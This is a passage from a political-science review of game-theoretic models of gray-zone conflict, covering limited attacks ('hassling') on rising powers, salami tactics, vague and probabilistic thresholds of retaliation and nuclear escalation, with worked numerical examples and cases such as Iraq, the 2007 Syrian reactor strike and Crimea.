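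The declining state can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 if it fights now. The rising state can hand over all of this year's yield to avoid war, but from next year it will give up at most 0.45 a year, because it could keep the other 0.55 by fighting. Those later transfers are worth 4.05 today, so peace is worth at most 5.05 to the declining state, and it goes to war.

In general, let p₁ and p₂ be the declining state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ the value of next year relative to this year, and c and k the costs of war to the declining and the rising state. No peaceful bargain exists when

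p₁ + [δ/(1 − δ)](p₁ − p₂) − (c + δk) > 1.

The left side is the amount the declining state needs in the first year, and 1 is the most it can receive. In the example, the left side is 1.45. It would be exactly 1 if the chance of winning fell by 15 percentage points instead of 20.

Schram (2021) argues in *Hassling* that when a rising power's growth rules out a peaceful bargain, limited attacks, or hassling, can weaken it enough to avert a preventive war. Suppose sabotage in the example holds the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.5. The rising state would then concede up to 0.55 a year, and peace could be worth up to 5.95 to the declining state. The declining state prefers this to war if hassling reduces its payoff by less than 0.45.

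The rising state can also gain. If sabotage reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.2, the rising state has to give it 5.7 to match the value of war. The rising state then keeps 4.3, compared with 3.5 after a war. It is therefore better off under sabotage than in a war, provided the sabotage does less than 0.8 of damage beyond slowing its rise.

The main advantage of hassling over arms control in this setting is probably that it doesn't need the rising state's consent. The rising state could achieve the same thing with fewer losses by slowing its own rise, for instance by giving up a weapons programme. But its rival would have to be able to verify the concession, and a state that admits inspectors also shows them where it is weak.

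Laboratory evidence supports the link between the size of the shift and the risk of war. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), participants played a two-stage bargaining game in which one side grew stronger between the stages, and they fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. The historical cases are harder to interpret. Schram examines Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014, treating Russia as the state trying to stop a rival's rise. In Iraq and Ukraine, the hassling state later invaded. Hassling may have postponed both invasions, but it did not permanently remove the motive for them.

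In Liu's model, hassling might keep the peace by making victory less valuable, even though it does not slow the rising state. The hassling would continue after the war, as guerrilla fighting can after a government falls. If it destroyed a fifth of the resource every year, war in the example would be worth only 0.6 × 8 − 0.5 = 4.3 to the declining state. Peace could still offer about 5, less a small cost for keeping the hassling going. Both states would agree to end the hassling once power had shifted. This logic suits militias, which may outlive the government that armed them, better than cyberattacks, few of which would continue after a total defeat.

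### When a well-known ability backfires

In the models so far, hassling helps the state that does it. But a rival that expects to be hassled will plan for it, and *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), a draft of an article published in 2022, shows that a defender can lose by becoming better at hassling. In this model, only ability that the rival can see can hurt the defender.

The challenger moves first and chooses how much to invest, t, in its future strength, for example in a nuclear programme. The investment adds t to its chance of winning a later war. The defender observes t and then chooses to go to war at once, accept the investment or hassle the challenger. Hassling at level h lowers the challenger's future chance of winning by h and reduces the defender's payoff by h²/F, where a higher F means a more capable defender. Finally, the two states divide a prize worth 1 according to their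 strength at that point.

Each unit of hassling saves the defender one unit of the prize, so it gains h − h²/F. The best level is h = F/2, which leaves a net gain of F/4. If the two sides' costs of war add up to w, the defender will tolerate any investment up to

t = w + F/4

and will fight over anything larger. The challenger would like to invest exactly that much. However, F depends partly on past operations that everyone has seen and partly on something only the defender knows, such as its willingness to use its weapons. The challenger can make the safe investment, which even the less able type of defender would tolerate, or a riskier one that only the more able type would tolerate.

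In Schram's main example, war would reduce the challenger's payoff by 0.4 and the defender's by 0.1, and each side would win with probability 0.5. The challenger assigns a probability of 0.2 to the less able type. A public improvement then raises F from 0.5 to 0.6 for the less able type and from 0.7 to 1.3 for the more able one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe investment | 0.625 | 0.650 |
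| Challenger's expected payoff from it | 0.395 | 0.170 |
| Risky investment | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Challenger's expected payoff from it | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| Challenger's choice | safe | risky |
| Chance of war | 0 | 0.2 |

Before the improvement, the risky investment is only slightly larger than the safe one, so the gain does not justify a one-in-five chance of war. Afterwards the gap is much wider, and the challenger takes the risk. Schram calls this emboldening. The more able type's payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.40, the value of war to either type, and the less able type still gets 0.40. The challenger is also worse off, because its best choice now gives it a lower payoff than before.

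A defender can also end up worse off without a war, by becoming more predictable. In an example with the same costs of war and two equally likely types, the improvement raises F from 0.5 to 0.8 for the less able type and from 1 to 1.1 for the more able one. The challenger makes the safe investment both before and after the improvement, but that investment grows from 0.625 to 0.7. Before the improvement, the more able type benefited from the challenger's caution, because the challenger could not rule out a defender that would rather fight than hassle. The improvement makes the two types more alike, so the challenger has less reason to hold back, and the more able type's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475.

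Schram shows that in this model a public improvement can backfire only through emboldening or predictability. He counts an improvement as backfiring only if no type gains and at least one loses. His most practical conclusion, that an improvement never backfires if it also raises the defender's payoff from war, depends on this definition. The less able type always ends up with its war payoff, so any rise in that payoff makes it better off and the case no longer counts. But a defence ministry that took the rule as a guarantee could still do worse on average. If the improvement in the last example also lowered the defender's cost of war by 0.01, the more able type's payoff would still drop from 0.525 to 0.485, and the average over both types would fall too.

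Schram's case is Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. In 1998 the United States responded to Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors with Operation Desert Fox, four days of bombing. Saddam Hussein kept the inspectors out, although he had little to hide. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had feared exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran more than he feared American retaliation, and that Iraq could have absorbed another strike. In recorded conversations, his advisers also expected air strikes rather than ground troops. American skill at limited bombing may therefore have made the consequences of defiance seem bearable.

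The interview and recordings are good evidence of what Saddam expected. Schram concedes that we cannot know whether Saddam would have admitted the inspectors if the United States had been worse at bombing. The attacks of September 2001 are also a simpler explanation for the war, since they made American leaders much less tolerant of a risk that Saddam had already decided to take.

### Two games with a hidden type

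Kenkel and Schram change what the defender keeps secret. In their model, the secret is the defender's type, which determines its payoff from war and may also affect how well it can hassle. A strong type has a high payoff from war, whether because of its weapons, resolve or domestic politics. Two small games show how much the results can depend on the link between a defender's payoff from war and its ability to hassle.

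The challenger decides whether to transgress, for example by seizing territory or starting a weapons programme. If it abstains, it gets 0 and the defender keeps the whole prize, worth 1. If it transgresses, the defender can accept, hassle or go to war. If the defender accepts, the challenger gets 1 and the defender gets 0. The challenger gets 0.3 if the defender hassles and 0.1 if the defender goes to war. The defender's payoffs from hassling and war depend on its type.

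| | Hassling | War | Defender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, weak type | 0.05 | 0.1 | war |
| Game 1, strong type | 0.3 | 0.2 | hassling |
| Game 2, weak type | 0.5 | 0.2 | hassling |
| Game 2, strong type | 0.3 | 0.4 | war |

In the first game, the strong type of defender is better at both hassling and war, as a state with hidden cyber weapons might be. The weak type fights because its payoff is 0.1 from war and only 0.05 from hassling. The strong type would get 0.2 from war but 0.3 from hassling, so it hassles. Only the defender that is worse at war therefore fights. If hassling were impossible, both types would fight, since even the weak type prefers 0.1 to the 0 it would get by accepting.

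In the second game, the type that is stronger in war is worse at hassling. Kenkel and Schram suggest the example of a leader who expects the public to rally behind a war but give no credit for sanctions. The weak type hassles and gets 0.5, while the strong type fights and gets only 0.4. If hassling were not an option, the strong type would get 0.4 and the weak type 0.2, so the strong type would do better, as usual.

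The challenger transgresses in both games because every response leaves it with more than 0. If war in the first game gave it −0.5 instead of 0.1, it would transgress only when it believed the chance of facing a weak defender was below three eighths. Evidence that the defender was strong would then encourage the challenger to transgress, so the defender would gain nothing by advertising its strength.

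### Results that do not depend on the bargaining procedure

Results from two small games might not hold for other sequences of moves. Real negotiations also include offers, counteroffers, bluffs and deadlines, and states follow no fixed procedure. Kenkel and Schram address this with mechanism design, a branch of game theory used to find what every possible procedure must have in common.

However the bargaining goes, each type of defender ends up either at war or with a settlement worth V, for which it may have had to hassle at some level h. Two requirements limit these outcomes. First, no type can do better by copying another type. Second, no type can end up with less than its payoff from war, because it could always fight. A theorem called the revelation principle guarantees that every equilibrium of every bargaining game has a corresponding list of outcomes, one for each type, that meets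 the first requirement. Anything true of all the lists that meet both requirements is therefore true of every equilibrium of these games.

Without hassling, if the weak type fights, the strong type must fight too. Banks proved this traditional result in 1990, Fey and Ramsay extended it in 2011, and the same method derives it in a few lines. Let W be a type's payoff from war, and suppose the weak type fights while the strong type settles for V. The weak type could copy the strong type and settle, so it fights only if W(weak) ≥ V. The strong type could fight, so it settles only if V ≥ W(strong). Together these imply that W(weak) ≥ W(strong), which is a contradiction because the strong type is defined as the one with the higher payoff from war.

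Hassling breaks the argument because the same settlement no longer has the same value for both types. Let K(h) be the cost of hassling at level h, which differs between types. The weak type now fights only if W(weak) ≥ V − K(h, weak), and the strong type settles only if V − K(h, strong) ≥ W(strong). Both can be true, as long as

W(strong) − W(weak) ≤ K(h, weak) − K(h, strong).

The weak type can fight while the strong type settles, but only if strength raises the payoff from hassling at least as much as it raises the payoff from war. In the first game, strength adds 0.25 to the payoff from hassling and 0.1 to the payoff from war, so the condition holds.

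Kenkel and Schram's main results extend this comparison to any number of types. "Fights more" here includes ties.

| Effect of strength in war on hassling | Who fights more | Who ends up better off |
|---|---|---|
| Makes hassling costlier | stronger types | weaker types, among those that settle; stronger types, among those that fight |
| Makes hassling cheaper, but adds more to the payoff from war | stronger types | stronger types |
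| Makes hassling cheaper by more than it adds to the payoff from war | weaker types | stronger types |

Only the middle row reproduces both traditional findings, that stronger types fight more and do better. In the top row, the defender's payoff falls as strength rises, then climbs once war becomes the better choice. The second game belongs in the top row. Its strong type does worse than its weak type, but would do better if its payoff from war were 0.6 instead of 0.4.

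In a traditional model, a state gets better settlement terms only by running a greater risk of war. When the model includes hassling, a defender that avoids war gets better terms only if it hassles more, and two defender types that hassle equally get the same terms. A state that spends resources on low-level operations with no visible return may therefore be getting better settlement terms from them.

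This generality limits what the results can predict. The table's last two rows depend on how much hassling states choose, which can vary with the procedure. Kenkel and Schram give a condition, based only on costs and war payoffs, that guarantees stronger types fight more. They show that no equivalent condition exists for the opposite result, because types that do not hassle have no costs to compare. The amount of hassling is even less predictable. When strength makes hassling costlier, almost any pattern in which stronger types hassle less can arise under some procedure. An analyst can therefore use these results to judge which kind of defender is more likely to go to war, but not to forecast how many cyberattacks or sanctions to expect.

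### The strike on Syria's reactor

Kenkel and Schram's main example is Operation Outside the Box. Israel discovered that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, in 2006 by their account and in 2007 by Schram's. Israeli leaders regarded a nuclear-armed Syria as a threat to their country's existence, and Israel had a secret way to disable Syrian air defences electronically. In a traditional model, this combination of a strong motive to fight and a hidden advantage in fighting leads to war.

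In 2007, Israel used the electronic attack to get its aircraft through to the Syrian reactor, destroyed it and stopped there. The strike did not permanently rule out a Syrian bomb, as overthrowing the government might have done. But Israel's secret capability was even more useful in a raid than it would have been in a war, and the raid required far fewer resources. Israel corresponds to the strong type in the first game.

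The case shows that the mechanism is plausible, but it gives weaker support to the more surprising half of the result, the claim that a less capable Israel would have gone to war. Without the electronic weapon, Israel might have tried a riskier raid or lived with the reactor. To test the claim, a researcher would need to find defenders that faced similar threats, lacked good limited options and went to war for that reason.

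### When limited action can get out of hand

In these games, the defender can choose hassling and be sure that war will not follow. Kenkel and Schram drop that assumption in their follow-up, *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (2024). Every limited action now risks accidental war, and bolder actions win more of the prize at greater risk. For example, a cautious action secures 40% of the prize with a 5% risk of war, while a bold one secures 75% with a 20% risk.

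Resolve here means a higher payoff from war. If the actions don't reduce the defender's payoff, and war is worth −2 to a less resolved defender and −1 to a more resolved one, the more resolved defender is bolder. This is the logic of nuclear brinkmanship, in which the side less afraid of disaster accepts more risk. Kenkel and Schram then let the actions reduce payoffs by amounts that depend on resolve. War is now worth −0.3 to the less resolved defender and −0.1 to the more resolved one. The cautious action reduces their payoffs by 0.45 and 0.1 respectively, and the bold action by 0.5 and 0.4.

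| | Cautious action | Bold action | Risk of war chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free actions, less resolved | 0.28 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Free actions, more resolved | 0.33 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Costly actions, less resolved | −0.085 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Costly actions, more resolved | 0.275 | 0.18 | 5% |

With costly actions, the less resolved defender takes four times the risk of the more resolved one, because being bold adds less to its costs. Any action costs the less resolved defender a lot, but the bold action costs only 0.05 more than the cautious one, so it has little reason to hold back. The more resolved defender can act cautiously at low cost, and acting boldly would add 0.3.

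A modeller who wants to predict accidental escalation therefore needs to know how much a state loses by taking each further step, as well as by acting at all. This refinement seems sensible for hybrid conflict, because one state may lose little by spreading disinformation but a lot by moving on to sabotage, while the reverse may be true for another.

### Limited conflict as reassurance

In all these models, the defender is the side with private information. In practice, the defender often knows less than the challenger, especially about what the challenger wants. A rising state might be content with a little more influence, or it might intend to dominate its neighbours, and it would claim the limited aim either way.

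*Hedging for Better Bets* studies this problem in a model where neither state is sure whether their interests conflict. In that model, limited containment short of war makes a rising state's cooperative behaviour more believable. For example, suppose a hostile rising state can take a payoff of 5 now, or behave well and take 10 later, when it is stronger. It will behave well, so good behaviour reveals nothing. If the declining state slightly contains even well-behaved rivals, reducing the later payoff to 4, the hostile state will take the 5 at once. A state that still behaves well is then probably friendly.

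Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, extend the idea to a rising state that chooses how far to challenge the status quo, and so how far power will shift. The declining state can respond with anything from inaction to hassling to full-scale war. They find that having limited responses available rules out war and lets the rising state show its aims by holding back. The declining state can even gain from allowing its rival to grow at some cost, because the rival's choice of how far to grow reveals information about its aims. These findings contradict a common argument that uncertainty about intentions often causes preventive wars against states that meant no harm.

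These findings seem to conflict with Schram's earlier warning that a visible ability to hassle may embolden a rival, but the two can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. When the challenger is unsure how much the defender will tolerate, a better ability to hassle can tempt it to go further. When the defender is unsure what the challenger wants, hassling gives it an alternative to trusting the challenger or going to war. Most real rivalries involve both kinds of uncertainty, so a government would have to judge which is greater before deciding whether to display its abilities. In *The Shadow of Deterrence*, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) argue that a challenger may confine itself to the gray zone because it fears escalation, which is another reason not to treat every limited attack as a failure of deterrence.

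### Does strength in war bring strength below it?

Almost every result above depends on whether the things that make a state better at war also make it better at hassling. Mathematics can't settle this, and Kenkel and Schram treat it as an empirical question, one that varies from case to case. They draw on military research to suggest answers.

Many capabilities are useful in both hybrid conflict and conventional war. Aircraft that can bomb a single weapons plant can also fight in a conventional war, and cyber weapons, electronic attack and the ability to disrupt satellites are useful there too. Transport aircraft can carry special forces on a small mission or supply an army. Militant groups that a state supports can harass its rival for years and then fight beside the state's own troops.

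Other capabilities are more specialised. American naval leaders have suggested that large warships built for major battles may handle gray-zone encounters in the Pacific poorly. A capability's usefulness can also depend on the kind of war. Air power helps much less in a long campaign against insurgents than in a conventional war, so a defender that would face an insurgency may find that its bombers make hassling more attractive but war no easier. Politics can also affect the appeal of hassling and war differently, if voters reward a leader for fighting but not for imposing sanctions, or if an industry would profit from sanctions but lose from a war.

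Budget limits also encourage states to specialise. A state that spends heavily on preparing for war tends to have less left for the means to hassle, just as the defender in Balcaen, Du Bois and Buts's model had less left for hybrid defence.

If strength in war makes hassling harder, a modeller who knows only this can conclude that the stronger type fights more. When strength helps with both, as Kenkel and Schram believe it often does, the modeller also has to know which it helps more, which means measuring the value of a successful raid and the value of a war on the same scale. Military research can show that a weapon is useful for both purposes, but it rarely measures usefulness in this way. Kenkel and Schram also relax the assumption that a single hidden trait determines both abilities. Their main results hold when war payoffs and hassling costs vary separately, but the modeller still has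 to compare magnitudes.

A planner also has to distinguish hidden strength from visible strength. Kenkel and Schram compare types that the challenger cannot tell apart, so the challenger makes the same move against each. A government that announces a new cyber command changes what its rival expects, and the rival may then invest more or less than before. Schram's model of public ability is a better guide to such a purchase, and it can give the opposite result. In Kenkel and Schram's first game, the type that is better at hassling gets 0.3 instead of 0.1. In Schram's example of emboldening, a defender that becomes visibly better at hassling gains nothing if it is the less able type and loses 0.05 if it is the more able one.

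## Representing the threshold of armed retaliation

In most of the games so far, the players knew where hybrid conflict ended and war began, and a hybrid attack stayed below that threshold by assumption. Real challengers have to decide how far to go. To represent what stops them, a modeller can treat the threshold as a fixed line, a line whose position the challenger can only guess, or a risk of war that grows with every act.

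### A line, a guess or a rising risk

Suppose a challenger chooses the intensity x of its attack on a scale from 0 to 10. Its gain, after the cost of the operation, is 12x − x². This peaks at x = 6, because beyond that point extra intensity adds more cost than benefit. A war would reduce the challenger's gain by another 200.

If the defender will go to war over any attack above level 4, and the challenger knows this, the challenger attacks at exactly 4 and war never happens. Making war more damaging changes nothing, because the challenger already avoids it. If the threshold were 8, the challenger would stop at 6 for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

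Now suppose the challenger knows only that the line lies between 2 and 10, with every position equally likely. Each step above 2 raises the chance of war by 12.5 percentage points and the expected loss by 25. The first step gains the challenger only 7, so it stays at 2. If its loss from war were only 32, it would go up to 4 and accept a one-in-four chance of war. In both cases the challenger stops lower than it would if the line were known to be at 6, its average position. But when the loss from war is small enough for the challenger to risk it, vagueness also creates a chance of war that a known line would avoid.

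An alliance's threshold for retaliation may be vague because its members have to agree before they act. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies coalitions that decide jointly whether to retaliate, and finds that choosing a voting rule means trading off credible deterrence against the risk of escalation.

The third approach comes from the deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1966 that a main consequence of limited war, and perhaps a main purpose, is "to raise the risk of larger war". *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) starts from this passage. On this view, a misread map, a faulty warning system or an officer who exceeds orders can start a war that neither government chose.

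In the example, let each unit of intensity add 2 percentage points to the chance of war, and let L be the cost of war to the challenger. Its expected payoff is

12x − x² − 0.02Lx,

which is highest at x = 6 − 0.01L.

| Cost of war to the challenger | Intensity it chooses | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12% |
| 200 | 4 | 8% |
| 400 | 2 | 4% |
| 600 | 0 | 0 |

A defender can restrain this challenger by raising either the cost of war or the risk of war per unit of attack intensity. If the cost starts at 200, doubling either one cuts the intensity from 4 to 2. Doubling the cost also lowers the chance of war from 8% to 4%, but doubling the risk per unit leaves it at 8%.

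The difference between a hidden line and a growing risk matters most in a long campaign. If the defender has a hidden but fixed line and leaves an attack at 4 unanswered, the challenger learns that the line is above 4 and can safely repeat the attack. If attacks can instead lead to war by accident, each repetition carries the same 8% risk, and the cumulative chance of war exceeds one half after nine attacks.

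States sometimes risk armed retaliation for reasons other than frightening an opponent. Kenkel and Schram point to Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, which could provoke a Russian strike on supply routes in NATO countries. Western leaders accept that danger because the weapons help Ukraine fight, not because they expect Russia to back down first.

### Salami tactics

A known threshold for retaliation encourages what Schelling called salami tactics, in which a state takes what it wants in steps too small to fight over. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a scenario set in Cold War Berlin. The Soviet Union sends a division to calm clashes on the border, then cuts the corridor to West Berlin, and then East Germany offers to supply the city. None of these steps is clearly an invasion, but by the end the Soviet Union holds Berlin.

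*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) formally models expansion in small slices. Each slice is a fait accompli, a change made without the rival's consent, which the rival must then accept or try to reverse. The paper cites Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threats.

In the model, the challenger pays c to take a slice of influence i, and expects later gains of x_C. The defender loses i and fears further losses of x_D. Retaliation costs the defender r and has a probability v of undoing the change. The defender accepts the loss when

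r > v(i + x_D).

Suppose a defender loses 2 units by retaliating, and retaliation has a 0.3 probability of recovering what the challenger took. If the challenger takes 1 unit and the defender expects no further losses, the expected gain from retaliating is only 0.3, so the defender accepts the loss. If the challenger took 9 units at once, the expected gain would be 2.7, and the defender would retaliate. The challenger can therefore avoid retaliation by taking one unit at a time, but a defender that expected to lose all 9 would retaliate after losing the first.

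This gives the challenger a strong reason to make its aims look limited. When soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in 2014, Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops. He later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed these groups.

A challenger that expects the defender to accept will go ahead if i + x_C > c. Maass combines this with the defender's condition to get

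r > v(c + x_D − x_C),

and reads five conditions from it. Salami tactics appeal most when retaliation is costly, reversal is unlikely, the first move is cheap, the defender has little fear of further losses, and the challenger expects further gains. The combined formula is necessary but not sufficient, because the size of the slice has dropped out of it. If c = 1 and neither side expects anything to follow, taking all nine units at once satisfies the formula and still provokes retaliation.

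Retaliation in this model does not have to be military. If the challenger expects a punishment u, it will still act when

(1 − v)(i + x_C) > c + u.

In Maass's account of the annexation of Crimea, the United States had done little more after Russia's 2008 war in Georgia than fly a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and send humanitarian aid. In 2014 Putin probably expected sanctions, but he valued Crimea highly and had little reason to think anyone would reverse the seizure. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, estimated that sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. That was probably more than Putin had expected, since oil prices had not yet collapsed when he acted. A model in which armed force is the only response would leave out this weighing of sanctions against the value of Crimea.

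### Why the line stays high

A defender could try to defeat salami tactics by lowering its threshold for retaliation, so that even a small attack would lead to war. International law discourages this. The United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", and in 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved that term for "the most grave forms of the use of force". In *The Threshold Requirement in Asymmetric Conflicts*, Cohen and Bitton (2015) ask why powerful states accept such a permissive rule. They model a strong state whose weaker rival sponsors terrorism against it, but much of the reasoning applies to other attacks that a state can repeat.

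Suppose the strong state would lose 300 by going to war. If the two states met only once, it would fight only to prevent damage above 300. When attacks continue, war can also prevent future damage. With next year again valued at 0.9 of this year, a loss that recurs every year counts as ten times its yearly amount. Attacks that do 20 of damage a year then add up to a loss of 200, so the strong state would not go to war to stop them.

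The strong state might still threaten war if the damage ever rises above 20. The threat looks credible if backing down would encourage the rival to raise the damage to 30 a year. The damage would then total 300, plus the harm from the provocation itself, so a war that ended the attacks would do slightly less harm.

But after a provocation, the rival can offer to return to 20. The strong state would still lose 300 by going to war, but 200 plus the harm already done by accepting the offer, so it accepts. The rival foresees this and ignores the line. The original threat is subgame perfect, but it is not renegotiation-proof, meaning that both sides would agree to abandon it after a provocation.

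A line at 100 holds in Cohen and Bitton's second example, where war would reduce the yearly damage to 70. Fighting brings a total loss of 300 + 700 = 1,000, while returning to the old level brings a loss of 1,000 plus the harm from the provocation. The strong state would rather fight if the line were crossed, so its rival does not cross it.

A stricter version of the test, which lets the two sides switch to any other durable arrangement, leaves only one level of damage:

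t = (1 − δ)C + δm.

Here C is the cost of war, m is the lowest achievable level of attacks, and δ is the weight on the next period. With C = 300, δ = 0.9 and m = 0, the threshold is 30. This is higher than the strong state would like, but only a tenth of the threshold in a single encounter. Repetition makes a defender much less tolerant of attacks, but the possibility of a deal keeps its tolerance from falling further.

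A strong state can therefore gain from anything that blocks a deal, such as a leader eager for war or a lack of mediators. Cohen and Bitton conclude that effective mediation would increase state-sponsored terrorism. This conclusion depends on their assumption that both sides know everything relevant, so the rival never crosses a line by mistake. If the rival has to guess where the line is, mediation may be the last chance to stop a war that neither side wants.

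Syria is their example of a successful deal. President Obama had threatened to respond if the Syrian government used chemical weapons. After it did, Russia brokered an agreement to remove them. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, instead argues that Russian disinformation about the attacks probably contributed to Obama's failure to enforce his red line. Both explanations could be true, but the effect of disinformation on his decision is much harder to establish than the existence of the deal.

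Cohen and Bitton treat the law as a product of what states already do. Maass's later article, *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025), gives the law more influence. The legal line that discourages invasion also discourages armed retaliation, because a government that bombs a rival over sabotage will struggle to win support at home and abroad. Cohen and Bitton report one legal answer to salami tactics, which is the growing acceptance that a victim may add up a series of small attacks when judging whether they amount to an armed attack. A modeller can represent this by setting the threshold on total damage instead of on each act.

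### Conventional forces and accidental nuclear war

When both states have nuclear weapons, neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited prize, but a conventional war might become nuclear by accident. In a 2025 model, Schram examines how this danger changes the conventional forces a defender needs.

The defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which sets its probability p of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to try to take the prize, and the defender decides whether to fight. Fighting continues until one side wins or an accident turns the war nuclear. The chance of a nuclear ending is

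n / [n + α/(p(1 − p))],

where n is the rate of accidents and α determines how quickly conventional fighting ends. Evenly matched armies fight longest, so they run the greatest risk. If α = 1 and n = 0.4, the chance is 9% when p = 0.5 but only 3.5% when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

Deterrence requires the defender to be willing to fight and the challenger to be unwilling. If v is the value of the prize, c the cost of fighting per unit of time and N the loss from a nuclear exchange, these conditions are

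p ≥ 1 − αv/(c + nN) for the defender, and p ≥ αv/(c + nN) for the challenger.

The values can differ between the two sides, but in the following example both sides have α = 1 and c = 10, and the nuclear danger nN adds 2 to the cost of fighting.

| Value of the prize | Nuclear danger | p at which the defender will fight | p at which the challenger holds back | p needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
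| 8 | no | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | yes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | no | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When the prize is valuable, as West Germany was in the Cold War, the defender's difficulty is deterring the challenger, and the nuclear danger helps. The difficulty with a minor prize is making the defender's willingness to fight believable, which the nuclear danger makes harder. The defender then needs more conventional forces than it would in a world without nuclear weapons. Salami tactics usually target minor prizes, so nuclear weapons are probably a poor substitute for conventional forces in countering these tactics.

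Nuclear danger need not make states cautious once they decide to use force. In 1956 the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops into Hungary and crushed the revolution in eight days. Schram treats the Soviet Union as the defender of the existing order and argues that it may have acted so forcefully to leave little time for a wider war to develop. An earlier model by Robert Powell, in which adding forces always raises the risk, predicts restraint instead. Schram's result depends on the assumptions that longer wars are more dangerous and that only the defender can arm. He acknowledges that some of his findings could fail if the challenger could arm too.

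### Efficiency or fear

Gannon and colleagues build their 2024 model around two reasons a challenger may limit itself. Limited means may be efficient, giving it most of what it wants with little effort or loss. This was so in the first example, where the challenger stopped at 6 even when war would have done it no harm. Alternatively, the challenger may want to use more force but hold back because the defender could escalate. A cyberattack chosen for its efficiency would be a failure of deterrence, while the same attack chosen for fear of escalation would be a partial success.

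An analyst cannot tell from the intensity of an attack alone which situation applies. The challenger in the first example would like to attack at 6. A second challenger, whose gain is 8x − x², would like to attack at 4. If both know that the defender will fight over anything above 4, both attack at 4. If the defender then becomes less willing to fight and its threshold rises to 6, the first challenger raises its attack to 6, while the second stays at 4. The analyst therefore has to compare cases in which the defender's willingness to fight differs.

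Gannon and colleagues also find that a defender that improves its gray-zone capabilities may bring about more peace or provoke a war. As in Balcaen, Du Bois and Buts's model, blocking hybrid attacks can lead a challenger to invade, but here the challenger can also do nothing. Suppose the challenger gets 0 from doing nothing, 3 from gray-zone attacks and 1 from war. If better defences reduce the 3 to −0.5, it goes to war. If war were instead worth −2, the same defences would produce peace.

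### Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018

The four authors tested the distinction on Russia and, with three co-authors, summarised the results in *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022), an article on the website E-International Relations. If fear of NATO restrains Russia, its interventions should be milder where NATO is more likely to fight. If Russia uses limited means because they are efficient, NATO's position should make little difference.

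Three cases fit the first prediction. Estonia had been a NATO member for three years when Russia launched denial-of-service attacks against it in 2007, after the removal of a Soviet-era statue. Estonian law enforcement handled the attacks. Georgia had only a loose prospect of membership in 2008, and Russia openly used massed conventional forces against it. Ukraine was an intermediate case in 2014 because it was not a member but bordered several, and Russia combined disguised troops, separatist allies and cyberattacks there.

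Another possible explanation is that Russia uses more force where it has more at stake. Delafield and colleagues reply that Crimea, with its naval base at Sevastopol, mattered more to Russia than the Georgian territories did, yet Russia showed more restraint in Ukraine.

The 2024 article also analyses a dataset of 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018. Interventions were less intense against NATO members. Russia might use special operations where the deterrent threat was weak, but shifted towards cyberattacks and election interference where it was stronger. The article concludes that NATO's threat appears to restrain Russia "in part", so efficiency may also explain some of the restraint.

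The pattern is good evidence that NATO's military threat matters in the gray zone, but it has other possible explanations. Crimea may have needed less force than Georgia. Maass describes the takeover as swift and largely bloodless, and the interim Ukrainian government told its personnel not to resist. A challenger that cared only about efficiency would not have sent massed armour against defenders who were not going to fight. NATO members may also differ from other targets in wealth, political stability or importance to Russia, and NATO may have been more willing to admit countries that Russia was less likely to attack.

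A dataset of interventions also omits the countries where Russia did nothing, whether from fear or lack of interest. *What is Escalation?* (2024), a study of how to measure crises, identifies this kind of selection as a basic obstacle to recognising successful deterrence, because states choose which disputes to enter. It adds that researchers still disagree about which words and actions are escalatory, so any scale of intensity is open to argument.

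### The case that deterrence is failing

Many analysts see gray-zone attacks as evidence that deterrence does not work. The Cipher Brief's *Gray Zone Warfare* attributes the growth of these attacks to the fact that they are low-cost, often succeed and can be denied, and that adversaries know a persuasive response is difficult. The RUSI commentary adds that the attacks divide alliances and delay a united response. Vonk and colleagues, however, consider punishment and denial still relevant, but no longer sufficient when a defender applies them only in the domain where the attack took place.

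People disagree about whether NATO deterred Russia in 2007 partly because they compare the cyberattacks on Estonia with different things. NATO did not prevent the attacks, so those who compare them with peace see a failure. Others see a success because NATO may have deterred something worse, like the 2008 war in Georgia. The factual question is what Russia would have done if it had been sure that NATO would not fight.

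Cheaper technology and greater fear of open war could each cause a rise in the number of attacks, such as Europe has recently experienced, so the rise does not show whether Russia limits its attacks out of fear or because limited attacks are more efficient. A change in NATO's willingness to fight would be more informative. If the United States withdrew forces from Europe and Russian attacks on NATO members became more violent while Russia's aims and resources stayed the same, that would support the fear explanation. If the attacks did not change, efficiency would look more likely. Records of which options Russian planners rejected, and why, would also help, but they rarely become available while a rivalry lasts.

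### What the invasion of 2022 implies

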